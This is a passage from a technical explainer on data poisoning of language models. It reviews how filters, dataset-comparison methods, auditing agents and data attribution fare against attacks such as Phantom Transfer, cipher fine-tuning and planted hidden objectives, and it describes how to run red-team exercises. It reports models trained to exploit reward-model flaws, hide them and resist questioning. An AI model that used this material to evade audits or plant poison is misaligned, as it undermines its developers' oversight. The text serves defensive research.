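| Word frequencies compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | None | 63% |
| Word frequencies compared with clean answers from the same teacher | An exact clean counterpart of the dataset | 61% |
| Language-model review | None | 54% |
| Language-model review with a briefing | The target and the full method | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | None | 33% |
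| Activation clustering | None | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | None | 63% |
| SPECTRE, another statistical filter | None | 58% |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | None | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | Thousands of labelled examples | 32% |

Across all four students, paraphrasing reduced the average success rate from 56% to 36%, and the briefed reviewer reduced it to 48%. Paraphrasing was the best of the defences a real team could use, but the success rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52% after paraphrasing. Each average comes from only four training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

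The classifier eliminated the attack when the target was Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets. It sorted answers into five groups, one clean and one for each of the four targets, with about 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The filters' detection rates explain most of these failures. Word counts and language-model review flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers. The versions without special knowledge also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the clean answers, so they were removing answers almost at random.

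The same filters did well against other attacks. The word-frequency filter and the ordinary reviewer caught every poisoned record in a dataset where the poison contained an invented trigger word. When briefed, the reviewer also caught all the poison in two datasets that planted unusual behaviour through plain facts. The word-frequency filter caught the poison in one of those datasets but missed it completely in the other.

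Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent replies, such as the name of a flower. GPT-5, when briefed on the attacks, found all 1,035 poisoned records in each and wrongly flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. The test was fairly easy because the poisoned prompts had a format that the clean ones lacked, and GPT-5 had the code for the hidden answers. In all of these attacks, a well-informed reader could see what was wrong with a poisoned record by looking at that record alone.

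Nobody has managed that with Phantom Transfer. In a follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), the same researchers concede that they don't know what the poison is. It probably isn't confined to the suspicious answers or dependent on exact wording, since it survived both the briefed reviewer and paraphrasing.

When the researchers altered the teacher's activations to make it write openly favourable text, the preference transferred less well than it did through the subtle answers. Their best guess is that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, so a slight bias in wording across thousands of answers conveys the same preference to different models.

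The effect of prompt type fits this explanation. A dataset of 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom, made the student name Catholicism more than half the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open prompts, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. The experiments on dose showed that success also depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number, so a developer could weaken the attack by mixing in plenty of trusted data.

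### How far the result goes

The experiments tested some filters under harder conditions than a typical attack would. Unless stated otherwise, every record in the dataset was poisoned, but activation clustering and spectral signatures look for a small group that differs from a clean majority. The researchers also ran both methods on representations from a general-purpose sentence model, although the methods were designed to look for backdoors in the student's own activations. The results are therefore weak evidence about how these two filters would handle a dataset in which a few per cent of the records are poisoned.

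The main target, getting a model to name Reagan as its favourite president, was also mild compared with leaking data or writing insecure code, and nobody has shown that the method can make a model do such things. The researchers did extend it to a model's claims about itself. Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers after poisoned training, compared with 16% after clean training. They tested only supervised fine-tuning on short answers and did not ask human reviewers to look for the poison.

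Checking the finished models gave mixed results. Direct questions, such as who the model was loyal to, led a GPT-5 judge to flag every model with the ordinary attack as suspicious, but the judge also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. It often failed to identify Reagan as the target. Petri, an automated auditing program, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. When the preference depended on a trigger, the judge flagged the answers to direct questions in 0% to 80% of evaluations, depending on the model, and never identified the backdoor.

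### Defences that compare whole datasets

Several defences from 2026 look for patterns across datasets instead of individual suspicious records. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that earlier ways to prevent subliminal learning require the defender to know which trait is being passed on. Their method, STIFLE, starts with several datasets that one teacher model wrote for different tasks. The blue team fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how each copy's parameters change.

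A skill such as coding will change the model a lot with some datasets and little with others. A trait that colours everything the teacher writes should cause nearly the same change every time. STIFLE looks for this consistent change by calculating

u = S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. If the changes in different directions vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

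Suppose four datasets move a model by 8, 2, 5 and 1 units in a "coding" direction, and by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 units in an "owl" direction. The averages are 4 and 1, so coding ranks higher by average. The variances are 7.5 and 0.005, so dividing each average by its variance gives coding a score of about 0.5 and owls a score of 200.

The team can then amplify this direction in the model and read its output. In the tests, models began to mention the favoured animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. However, the calculation always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested animal preferences in students that shared the teacher's base model. Phantom Transfer does not need a shared base, so the method would have to be tested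 against it separately.

*Defense via Consensus* (2026) fine-tunes models on data from different sources and favours outputs that several of the models support, so a preference from one bad supplier should be rejected. Egan and colleagues note that consensus methods work only if a minority of the datasets carry the trait, and do not stop any individual model from learning it. If all the suppliers had bought their answers from the same biased teacher model, the fine-tuned models would agree on its preference.

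*From Data to Behavior* (2026) amplifies faint signals in a model's representations of a dataset to try to predict, before training, what unintended behaviour the data would cause. Another approach is to train the model first, then compare its activations from before and after training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that this can reveal a planted behaviour that people cannot see in the data.

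A blue team can also track which model generated each dataset and test that teacher model for unwanted traits, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. This would work if the bias were in the teacher's parameters. In Phantom Transfer, though, the teachers were ordinary public models given a hidden instruction, so testing them without it would have found nothing. The provenance record would need to include every instruction the teacher received, and the supplier would need an attestation from trusted hardware to prove that none was missing.

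## Auditing a trained model and tracing behaviour back to data

Some poisoned records will get past every filter, so a blue team also has to examine the trained model. If the team finds unwanted behaviour, it has to identify the records responsible before it can repair the model properly.

### A blind auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether blue teams could find an objective that a red team had planted in a model through training.

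The red team started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score answers during RLHF. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. A language model then wrote articles, research abstracts and company memos that presented these flaws as real. After training Haiku on the documents, the red team trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to avoid admitting this. Haiku also began to exploit the other five, which appeared only in the documents. Versions not trained on the documents exploited those five much less.

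Four blue teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received its parameters and training data, including a sample of 4.5 million pretraining texts in which the red team had hidden about 450 of the invented documents. The fourth could only send prompts to the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | Looked at the model's internal features | 1.5 |
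| 2 | Model and data | Collected odd answers, then looked at internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, but no feature tools | Collected odd answers, then searched for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never found them | More than 70 |

The first two teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one subject. An auditor can look up the training texts that activate any feature most strongly. The researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. Looking up the training texts for one of those features led to the invented documents.

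Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer so that it read as if the model were already listing things it should not mention. Some completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for. Before running that search, the team found another clue by luck. The model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names for invented people, and one of those names also appeared in the fine-tuning data.

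Team 4 noticed strange behaviour but identified less than 15% of what the red team had planted. It could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to do each strange behaviour, whereas the other teams could check the data. Team 3 never used the parameters it was given, so its success suggests that the data made the difference. However, team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic, and comparing two teams can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

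After the game, Marks and colleagues tried a much simpler method called embedding search. A small model turns every text into a list of numbers and ranks the texts by their closeness to a query. When they used team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. An auditor could have read that far in a few minutes without running the suspect model. The feature tool had an advantage when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it. Embedding search usually failed on these examples because, unlike the recipe, the documents discussed AI.

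The game was easier than a real audit because the data contained a plain description of the hidden objective, which an attacker has no reason to include. The poisoned answers in Phantom Transfer, for example, look ordinary, and audits of models trained on them gave mixed results. The invented documents in the game were also next to one another in the sample, so a team that found one would find several. The game can't be used to rank the teams' methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size.

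Questioning a model may become less useful as models get better at hiding their flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two prompting methods had made the original reveal its invented flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the new version after it was trained to resist questioning. The researchers did not repeat the auditing game. Searching the training data should still work on such a model, since it doesn't depend on what the model reveals.

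### An auditing agent that can read the dataset

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models run too many fine-tuning jobs for a team of researchers to audit each one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 for these audits. The agent can read the customer's dataset, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run tests before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

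They tested the agent on eight attacks and five benign datasets, auditing each 20 times. A standard moderation filter found nothing harmful in most of the attack datasets. In two of them, the harmful examples were written in a cipher, so the model learned to answer dangerous requests in that cipher while still refusing them in plain English. Other attacks planted a backdoor, hid a few bad examples among many good ones, or used subliminal learning.

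| What the agent could use | Detection rate with no false positives | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The dataset, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the dataset and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% |

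The dataset helps because a question exposes an attack only if it contains the right cipher, trigger or instruction, which an auditor is unlikely to guess. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to send a dangerous request to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model couldn't make sense of the message, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which confirmed the agent's suspicion.

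An agent that reads one example at a time can easily miss rare poison. The dataset with hidden bad examples had only 10 poisoned examples out of 1,000, and the agent succeeded when another model first went through the whole dataset and pointed out suspicious records. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. When the agent did flag it, it often did so for the wrong reason, mistaking the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to bypass the model's safety training.

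The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. There were 100 audits of benign datasets, so the 1% false positive rate represents a single audit. If the threshold rises enough to exclude that audit, the agent with all the tools detects only 6.2% of attacks, fewer than it detects from the dataset alone. The combination that detected 45.3% with no false positives looks more dependable, although that result is also based on only five benign datasets.

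Some false alarms were also reasonable. For example, a model fine-tuned on harmless Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, and a provider would want to know this even though nobody had attacked the model.

Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each job, using only the dataset and questions to the models, and had another agent review the results and investigate further. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Each audit cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job, so even ten are affordable.

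A provider would still need people to review the alarms. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, an agent with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about six malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones.

### Auditing without the data

Outside auditors often get no training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent could audit a model without that data. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours with four training methods. One of the behaviours could contaminate a data pipeline, because the model inserted coded messages about AI welfare into its output whenever it seemed to be generating training data.

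Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit counted as successful if at least one guess was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which had another model write many text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's activations helped less. The training method mattered more than most of the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.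 The model in the blind auditing game had learned partly from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than one poisoned only with examples.

A good tool can sometimes make up for not having the training data. One model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training data had. This gave the agent a lead to test, and with that tool it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

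Other tools gave the agent misleading results. One altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents neglected useful tools. One such tool had the model continue plain text. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it didn't use this tool at all in two-thirds of audits.

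Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so these success rates are not detection rates. The benchmark does not measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

### From a bad output to the records behind it

When an audit turns up a bad output, the blue team needs to find the records that caused it. Researchers call this training data attribution.

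The most direct method is to remove a record, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Testing every record this way takes one training run per record, which *Concept Influence* (2026) calls prohibitively expensive even for small models. It could also miss poison. If 250 documents planted a backdoor, it would probably still work after removing any one of them, so no single document would appear responsible.

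A blue team can remove whole groups instead, such as everything from one supplier. This takes only one training run per group, but the team needs a good idea of which groups to test. It can also train models on many subsets of the data and fit a simple model that predicts a trained model's output from which records were in its subset.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without any retraining:

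influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training record, q is the bad output, and L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A record scores highly if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the bad output more likely. Sharply curved directions count for less because moving the parameters along them would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

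For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The bad output's gradient is (1, 1), record A's is (2, 0) and record B's is (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss curves four times as sharply in the first direction as in the second, A's score falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 1, so B becomes the more likely source of the bad output.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out.

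Searching for similar text takes much less compute than gradient-based methods. A blue team can look for exact matches, keywords or close embeddings, as in the auditing game. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that gradient-based methods can also find influential records that the model never repeats.

### How well tracing works, and what it costs

Influence estimates are now practical for fine-tuning datasets. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a compressed gradient for each training example and reuses it for later queries. For the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the smaller version of the index took up 334 GiB, and comparing 1,000 outputs with every example took less than four minutes. An earlier method needed 1,815 GiB and 18 minutes, and was less accurate.

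These times exclude building the index, which requires computing every gradient once. Li and colleagues have not tried the method on pretraining data. If storage and time grew in proportion to the number of documents, an index of the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would take up about 300 terabytes, and each batch of questions would take about two days.

They also compared their estimates with real retraining on a small scale. They removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT2-small with 50 random seeds. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. This is enough to choose which records to read first, but not to blame a particular record or supplier.

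Influence estimates are most useful when the cause looks nothing like the effect. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on insecure code leads a model to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A keyword search would not connect the two. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) left out the Hessian and used only the last four blocks of the model's layers, which made it possible to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. The paper then tested whether the method could link harmful answers to the insecure code. In a Mistral model, the method ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

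To judge whether high-scoring records are the right ones, researchers need to know what the model learned from which data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern, but the best result for facts was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Keyword search scored 100% on one pattern, compared with only 30% for influence estimates, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts.

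Poisoning is also hard to trace because attackers tend to plant the same thing many times. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. TRAK, a popular attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

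Keyword search still worked well in these tests because the invented facts contained distinctive names. A backdoor's trigger can be just as distinctive, so a blue team that knows the trigger should search for it before computing gradients.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the standard loss. If a model predicts the correct word with probability p, then

∇(standard loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(log-odds loss)

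When p is 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what the log-odds loss would give. The words that a model has learned best therefore contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents that were found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The test used fine-tuning data with a few relevant words per document, so the improvement may be smaller for poison that works through a slight bias in thousands of answers.

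*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes another weakness of gradients: the effect of one record spreads thinly over a huge number of parameters. It proposes tracing through the model's internal representations instead.

### Repairing the model

The most reliable repair is to roll back using provenance records, then retrain without the poison. To do this, the blue team also needs a complete list of the poisoned records. If it found 45% of 250 poisoned documents, the share EK-FAC found with repeated facts, about 140 would remain. In tests by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, but 140 might be enough. When one source supplied the poison, dropping everything from that source is safer than dropping only the records that tracing identified.

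Retraining without the relevant data may not remove what the model learned from it. In a test with Wikipedia by Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact reduced accuracy on those facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the full data got about 660 of the facts right. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong and about 400 right, and it also got some right that the first model had missed.

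The filter may have missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related text. A planted claim that appears nowhere else should be easier to remove. But dropping the original source will not be enough if other websites have repeated the claim or another model has paraphrased it. Removal worked better for grammar. In the larger models, accuracy on three of the four patterns fell to about chance or below.

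Reddy and colleagues tested removing training examples by influence score. They dropped the 20% of a fine-tuning dataset, about 188,000 examples, whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained several models on the rest. An automated attack on the models' safety training succeeded up to 22% less often than against models trained on the full dataset. Removal worked better than filtering with a language-model reviewer, and the models kept most of their abilities, but much of the vulnerability remained. The dataset wasn't deliberately poisoned, so the result may not apply to backdoors.

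One version of approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it, uses the same quantities as an influence function:

θ_new ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and n is the number of training records. The formula estimates what the parameters would have been without record z. It relies on the same assumptions as influence functions, and it becomes less accurate as the team removes more records, because it is exact only for very small changes. The 0.40 correlation for removing single examples is a reason for caution, since undoing a backdoor may require removing hundreds.

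If an audit has identified the bad behaviour, a developer can also train the model directly against it. In the language-switching tests by Souly and colleagues, this weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove it.

This kind of repair can also hide the problem. In *AuditBench*, training the models not to confess greatly reduced their confessions, yet all of them still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. That result was deliberate, but a developer who penalised only the answers an audit had caught could produce it by accident. The blue team should therefore test a repaired model with prompts that were not used in the repair, and compare its attack success rate with that of a model trained without the poisoned data.

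## Running the two teams as a repeated test

A repair that stops one attack may not stop a slightly different one, and attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. The two teams therefore need to work in rounds. The red team attacks, the blue team repairs whatever the attack exposed, and the red team attacks again.

### Scope and permission

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether strangers' text could reach its next model unnoticed. Before the red team plants anything, management signs a document that sets out which systems and routes the team may use, when the exercise ends and who can stop it early. The document has to cover data as well as computers, because the red team may see customers' records, and a supplier's licence may not allow the developer to copy the supplier's data for a test.

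The open web is off limits to the red team. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it in training, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Any developer's crawler can copy a public repository, so a red team that used this method would also be attacking companies that never agreed to be tested.

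A referee, the "white team" in NIST's definition, keeps a list of everything the red team plants. The blue team knows that an exercise will happen within, say, the next three months, but not when or which route the red team will use. If the blue team is about to respond in a costly way, such as by cancelling a real training run, the referee tells it that the alarm is part of a test.

### Choosing which attacks to test

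A team can't test everything, so it needs a way to see what it has left out. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the type of AI system, its life cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The team can turn these into a grid and mark each combination it has tested. One cell might cover an annotator who wants to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning and knows nothing about the filters.

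The taxonomy also numbers each kind of attack, which makes it easier to compare exercises from different years. Data poisoning, number 013, appears under two goals: making a system unusable and making it behave wrongly. A team that has planted only gibberish has tested the first but not the second.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that is unrelated to Intel's Atlas prototype. Version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims. It gives poisoned training data as an example under "persistence", because it can let an attacker keep access after the victim has changed every password.

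MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" techniques have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" techniques have worked in a real attack. A team with little time could start with the realized techniques. But the labels don't measure how dangerous a technique is, and a successful poisoning attack that nobody noticed would not count toward the "realized" label.

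MITRE (2026) has also begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios included prompt injection against companies' chatbots, so a team that tests data pipelines will probably have to write its own for now. Both catalogues list only known attacks, so the red team should keep some time for attacks that neither one lists.

### How much help to give the red team

Two proposals differ on how many advantages the red team should start with. *AI Integrity* proposes first giving the red team full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then removing these advantages in later rounds. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes adding advantages until the red team wins. These advantages include being able to insert large amounts of data at any point in training, practise against the blue team's methods,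 and examine the model's internals midway through training.

Both procedures are meant to find the least access an attack needs to succeed. Starting with full access shows sooner whether the attack is possible, and a blue team that wins under those conditions can skip the easier rounds. Starting with little access suits a developer who mainly worries about outsiders and wants to know how much access they would need.

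Forethought also has only one team change its methods at a time. The blue team freezes its filters and audits while the red team looks for a way past them. Once the red team succeeds, it freezes its attack while the blue team works on a response. If both changed at once, nobody could tell which change had altered the result.

When better techniques are not enough, the blue team gets a new power, such as a record of where all the training data came from. A developer could measure how much that record helps by comparing results with and without it. Forethought calls its proposal a rough research note and reports no trial of it.

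### Planting the data and waiting

The red team works on an isolated copy of the pipeline. *AI Integrity* recommends separate computers, replica pipelines and representative model checkpoints, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. It also acknowledges that the copy may not be realistic enough.

A developer can test a copy of a pipeline by comparing its predictions with real datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested their reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline on maze pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and it kept 3.0% of the archived pages. One crawl contained 34 of these pages, so they could expect about one in the released FineWeb data, and they found one. One page is weak evidence that the copy is accurate, but a prediction of 20 would clearly have been wrong.

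The planted text should be harmless even if it spreads beyond the test. The red team could invent a bicycle brake and a designer for it, mention both in several hundred comments, and later ask the trained model who designed the brake. A model trained without the comments has almost no chance of guessing the name.

The referee stores a hash of each comment with a secret identifier. The identifier stays out of the text because a random code would make the planted comments easy to spot. A rewriting step would change the hash, so the referee also searches for the invented names. A harmless claim tests the route better than it tests the behaviour, since filters and safety training that respond to dangerous content won't respond to a claim about a brake. To test a backdoor, the team can use a harmless stand-in, such as a switch from English to German.

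In some periods the red team should plant nothing. Otherwise a blue team that always reports an attack would look successful.

*Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes a simpler test used by Microsoft's Office 365 security team. The team created an account called "eviluser", gave it arbitrary activity and checked whether it came top of the list of alerts. This confirmed that the detector was running, but the made-up activity might not have resembled a real attacker's. *AI Integrity* recommends a similar check for data filters, using samples that any working filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. A blue team can run this check every day without a red team.

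Siva Kumar and colleagues consider red-team attacks the best test data, but found that matching an attack to the logs took an enormous amount of time. A red team might note only that someone ran a certain tool at a certain time. With tagged records, the referee can look up every planted item and avoid most of this work.

Bad habits among staff can also hide an attack. Microsoft's engineers often gave themselves administrator rights while debugging without using the approved system, which made their activity look almost the same as an intruder's. Engineers who edit stored datasets by hand would create the same problem, so a blue team should end that practice before trying to detect insiders.

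### Disclosure, repair and removal

When the detection period ends, the referee gives the blue team one planted record that it missed. The blue team then has to find the other planted records and every dataset and model that used them. This tests the provenance records realistically, since a real investigation often starts with a single bad record. The red team hands over its full list and notes only after this search.

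The blue team repairs the weakness and reruns the pipeline from the last clean version. The red team then repeats its original attack. If the attack fails, this shows only that the repair works against an attack the blue team has already studied. A filter built from the red team's comments may have learned to recognise only their style. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly warn about adjusting a detector to the traces of common attack tools.

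The retest should therefore include variations on the first attack and at least one attack that is new to the blue team. The referee can also keep a secret set of attacks that it uses only for measurement. If the detection rate rises for the disclosed attacks but not for the secret ones, the blue team has fitted its defence to the attacks it has seen.

Finally, the referee must show that the planted data is gone. The team destroys the isolated copy, including its backups, search indexes and trained models. The referee then searches the real pipeline for the stored hashes and invented names, and checks the provenance records for any job that read from the copy. For datasets that should not have changed, the referee can compare the current Merkle root with the one from before the exercise. If the roots match, nothing leaked into them. As with canaries, a model's failure to name the brake's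 designer is much weaker evidence that the data is gone.

### What to measure

Suppose the red team adds 10,000 comments to stored copies of web pages, and 400 of the resulting documents pass the ordinary filters. The blue team's poison check catches 300 of those, so 100 reach the training set. The table gives the six main measures for this example.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
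| Inclusion probability | Planted items in the final dataset, divided by attempts | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |
| Attack success rate | Share of test questions on which the model shows the planted behaviour | 30%, and 0% for a model trained without the comments |
| Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate | Share of planted items that the check flags when it also flags 1% of clean ones | 300 of 400 (75%) |
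| Time to detection | Time from planting to the first correct alert | 9 days |
| Share of affected models traced | Models that the blue team identifies, divided by all models that used the data | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Clean data lost | Share of good data that the blue team's checks and repairs remove | 1.4% |

The false positive rate has to stay the same from round to round. Otherwise the blue team could raise its detection rate by flagging more of everything. Reporting how much clean data was lost prevents a similar trick, in which the blue team could remove all the poison by deleting every page with comments.

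An inclusion probability means little unless the team says what counts as an attempt. HALFLIFE reports 0.13%, counting every sampled page as an attempt, including the many without comments. If only posted comments count, the probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

Time to detection matters most relative to the next step that is hard to undo. Nine days is fast enough if training starts on day 14, but too slow if it starts on day five. Siva Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about network intrusions, which usually take minutes to carry out and months to detect. They argue that a business gains only when the blue team interrupts an attack, which requires several steps: detect, alert, triage, gather context, plan a remedy and carry it out. Timing each step would show a data team where it loses the most time.

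### What a perfect score proves

A blue team that catches every planted item may still miss some items of the same kind. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching k independent items in a row is (1 − m)^k. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − m)^k = 0.05

so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is about 3/k when k is large. This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. After 60 catches out of 60, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, and after 300 out of 300 it could be 1%. If the team misses one item, the bound rises to about 4.7/k.

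Whether that is good enough depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker can plant. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and the attacker plants 5,000, the filter must miss fewer than 5% of them. Slightly more than 60 catches with no misses would support that rate. If the attacker plants 250,000, the filter must miss fewer than 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 catches with no misses to support. Even a miss rate that low might not be enough for a very large model. *AI Integrity* calculates that an attacker facing a filter with a 99.9% detection rate could still succeed with poison that made up only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token dataset.

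The items also have to be independent. If the red team makes 300 comments from one template, a filter that recognises the template will catch all of them, and the test gives little evidence about comments written in another way. The bound covers only the kind of attack that the red team sampled, so catching 300 invented brakes is no evidence that the filter would catch Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned answers look ordinary.

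### A second round

Suppose that in the first round the red team confirms Graf and colleagues' estimate of a 0.13% inclusion probability. At that rate, 250 documents require about 190,000 sampled pages and 6,300 comments.

The blue team responds with a text extractor that removes 90% of comments. If the remaining comments passed the later filters as often as before, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.013%. The attacker would then need about 1.9 million sampled pages and 63,000 comments, ten times as many as before.

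The attack now takes ten times as many comments only if the attacker keeps posting at random. Most comment sections run on WordPress, so an extractor that handles WordPress and a few other systems could catch 90% of comments while missing all those on the rarest systems. An attacker who worked this out would post only on the rarest systems. They would still have to search 1.9 million pages to find enough places to post, but they would again need only 6,300 comments. The retest should therefore target the comments that the extractor misses.

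The attacker can also switch to another route, such as publishing their own pages. The 3.0% survival rate for maze pages gives a rough idea of how many would survive. The prices below are invented.

| Route | Share of items that reach the dataset | Items needed for 250 documents | Assumed price per item | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random comments, before the repair | 4.0% | 6,300 | $0.02 | $130 |
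| Random comments, after the repair | 0.4% | 63,000 | $0.02 | $1,300 |
| The attacker's own archived pages | 3.0% | 8,300 | $0.05 | $420 |

At these prices, the red team switches from comments to its own pages. The repair has made comments ten times as expensive, but the cheapest attack now costs only about three times as much as before. The repair would have achieved nothing if an archived page cost less than about 1.5 cents, because the attacker would have used its own pages from the start. It would have its full effect if an archived page cost more than about 15 cents, since comments would still be the cheapest route.

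A blue team should therefore estimate the cost of every route in the same way:

cost = fixed cost + (price per item × documents needed ÷ share that survives)

The developer can then work on the easiest route for attackers until another becomes easier. Here, repairing the comment extractor a second time would be wasted effort until the developer had dealt with attackers' own pages.

The comparison is rough because the two survival rates come from different filters. Maze pages also contain nonsense, so competent articles would probably survive more often. An attacker also pays for pages that the crawler never collects, so the price per archived page has to include them.

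The cost of an insider attack is harder to estimate. Almost everything insiders write to the dataset stays there, so they need only about 250 records, but they risk their jobs and possibly prison. For an outsider who breaks in, the fixed cost is the break-in. *AI Integrity* proposes separate exercises for breaking in and for attacking the data, with intelligence agencies testing the networks and machine-learning security firms starting with access already granted. This makes it easier to find qualified people, but no exercise tests the whole attack, so the developer has to combine the results to estimate its cost.

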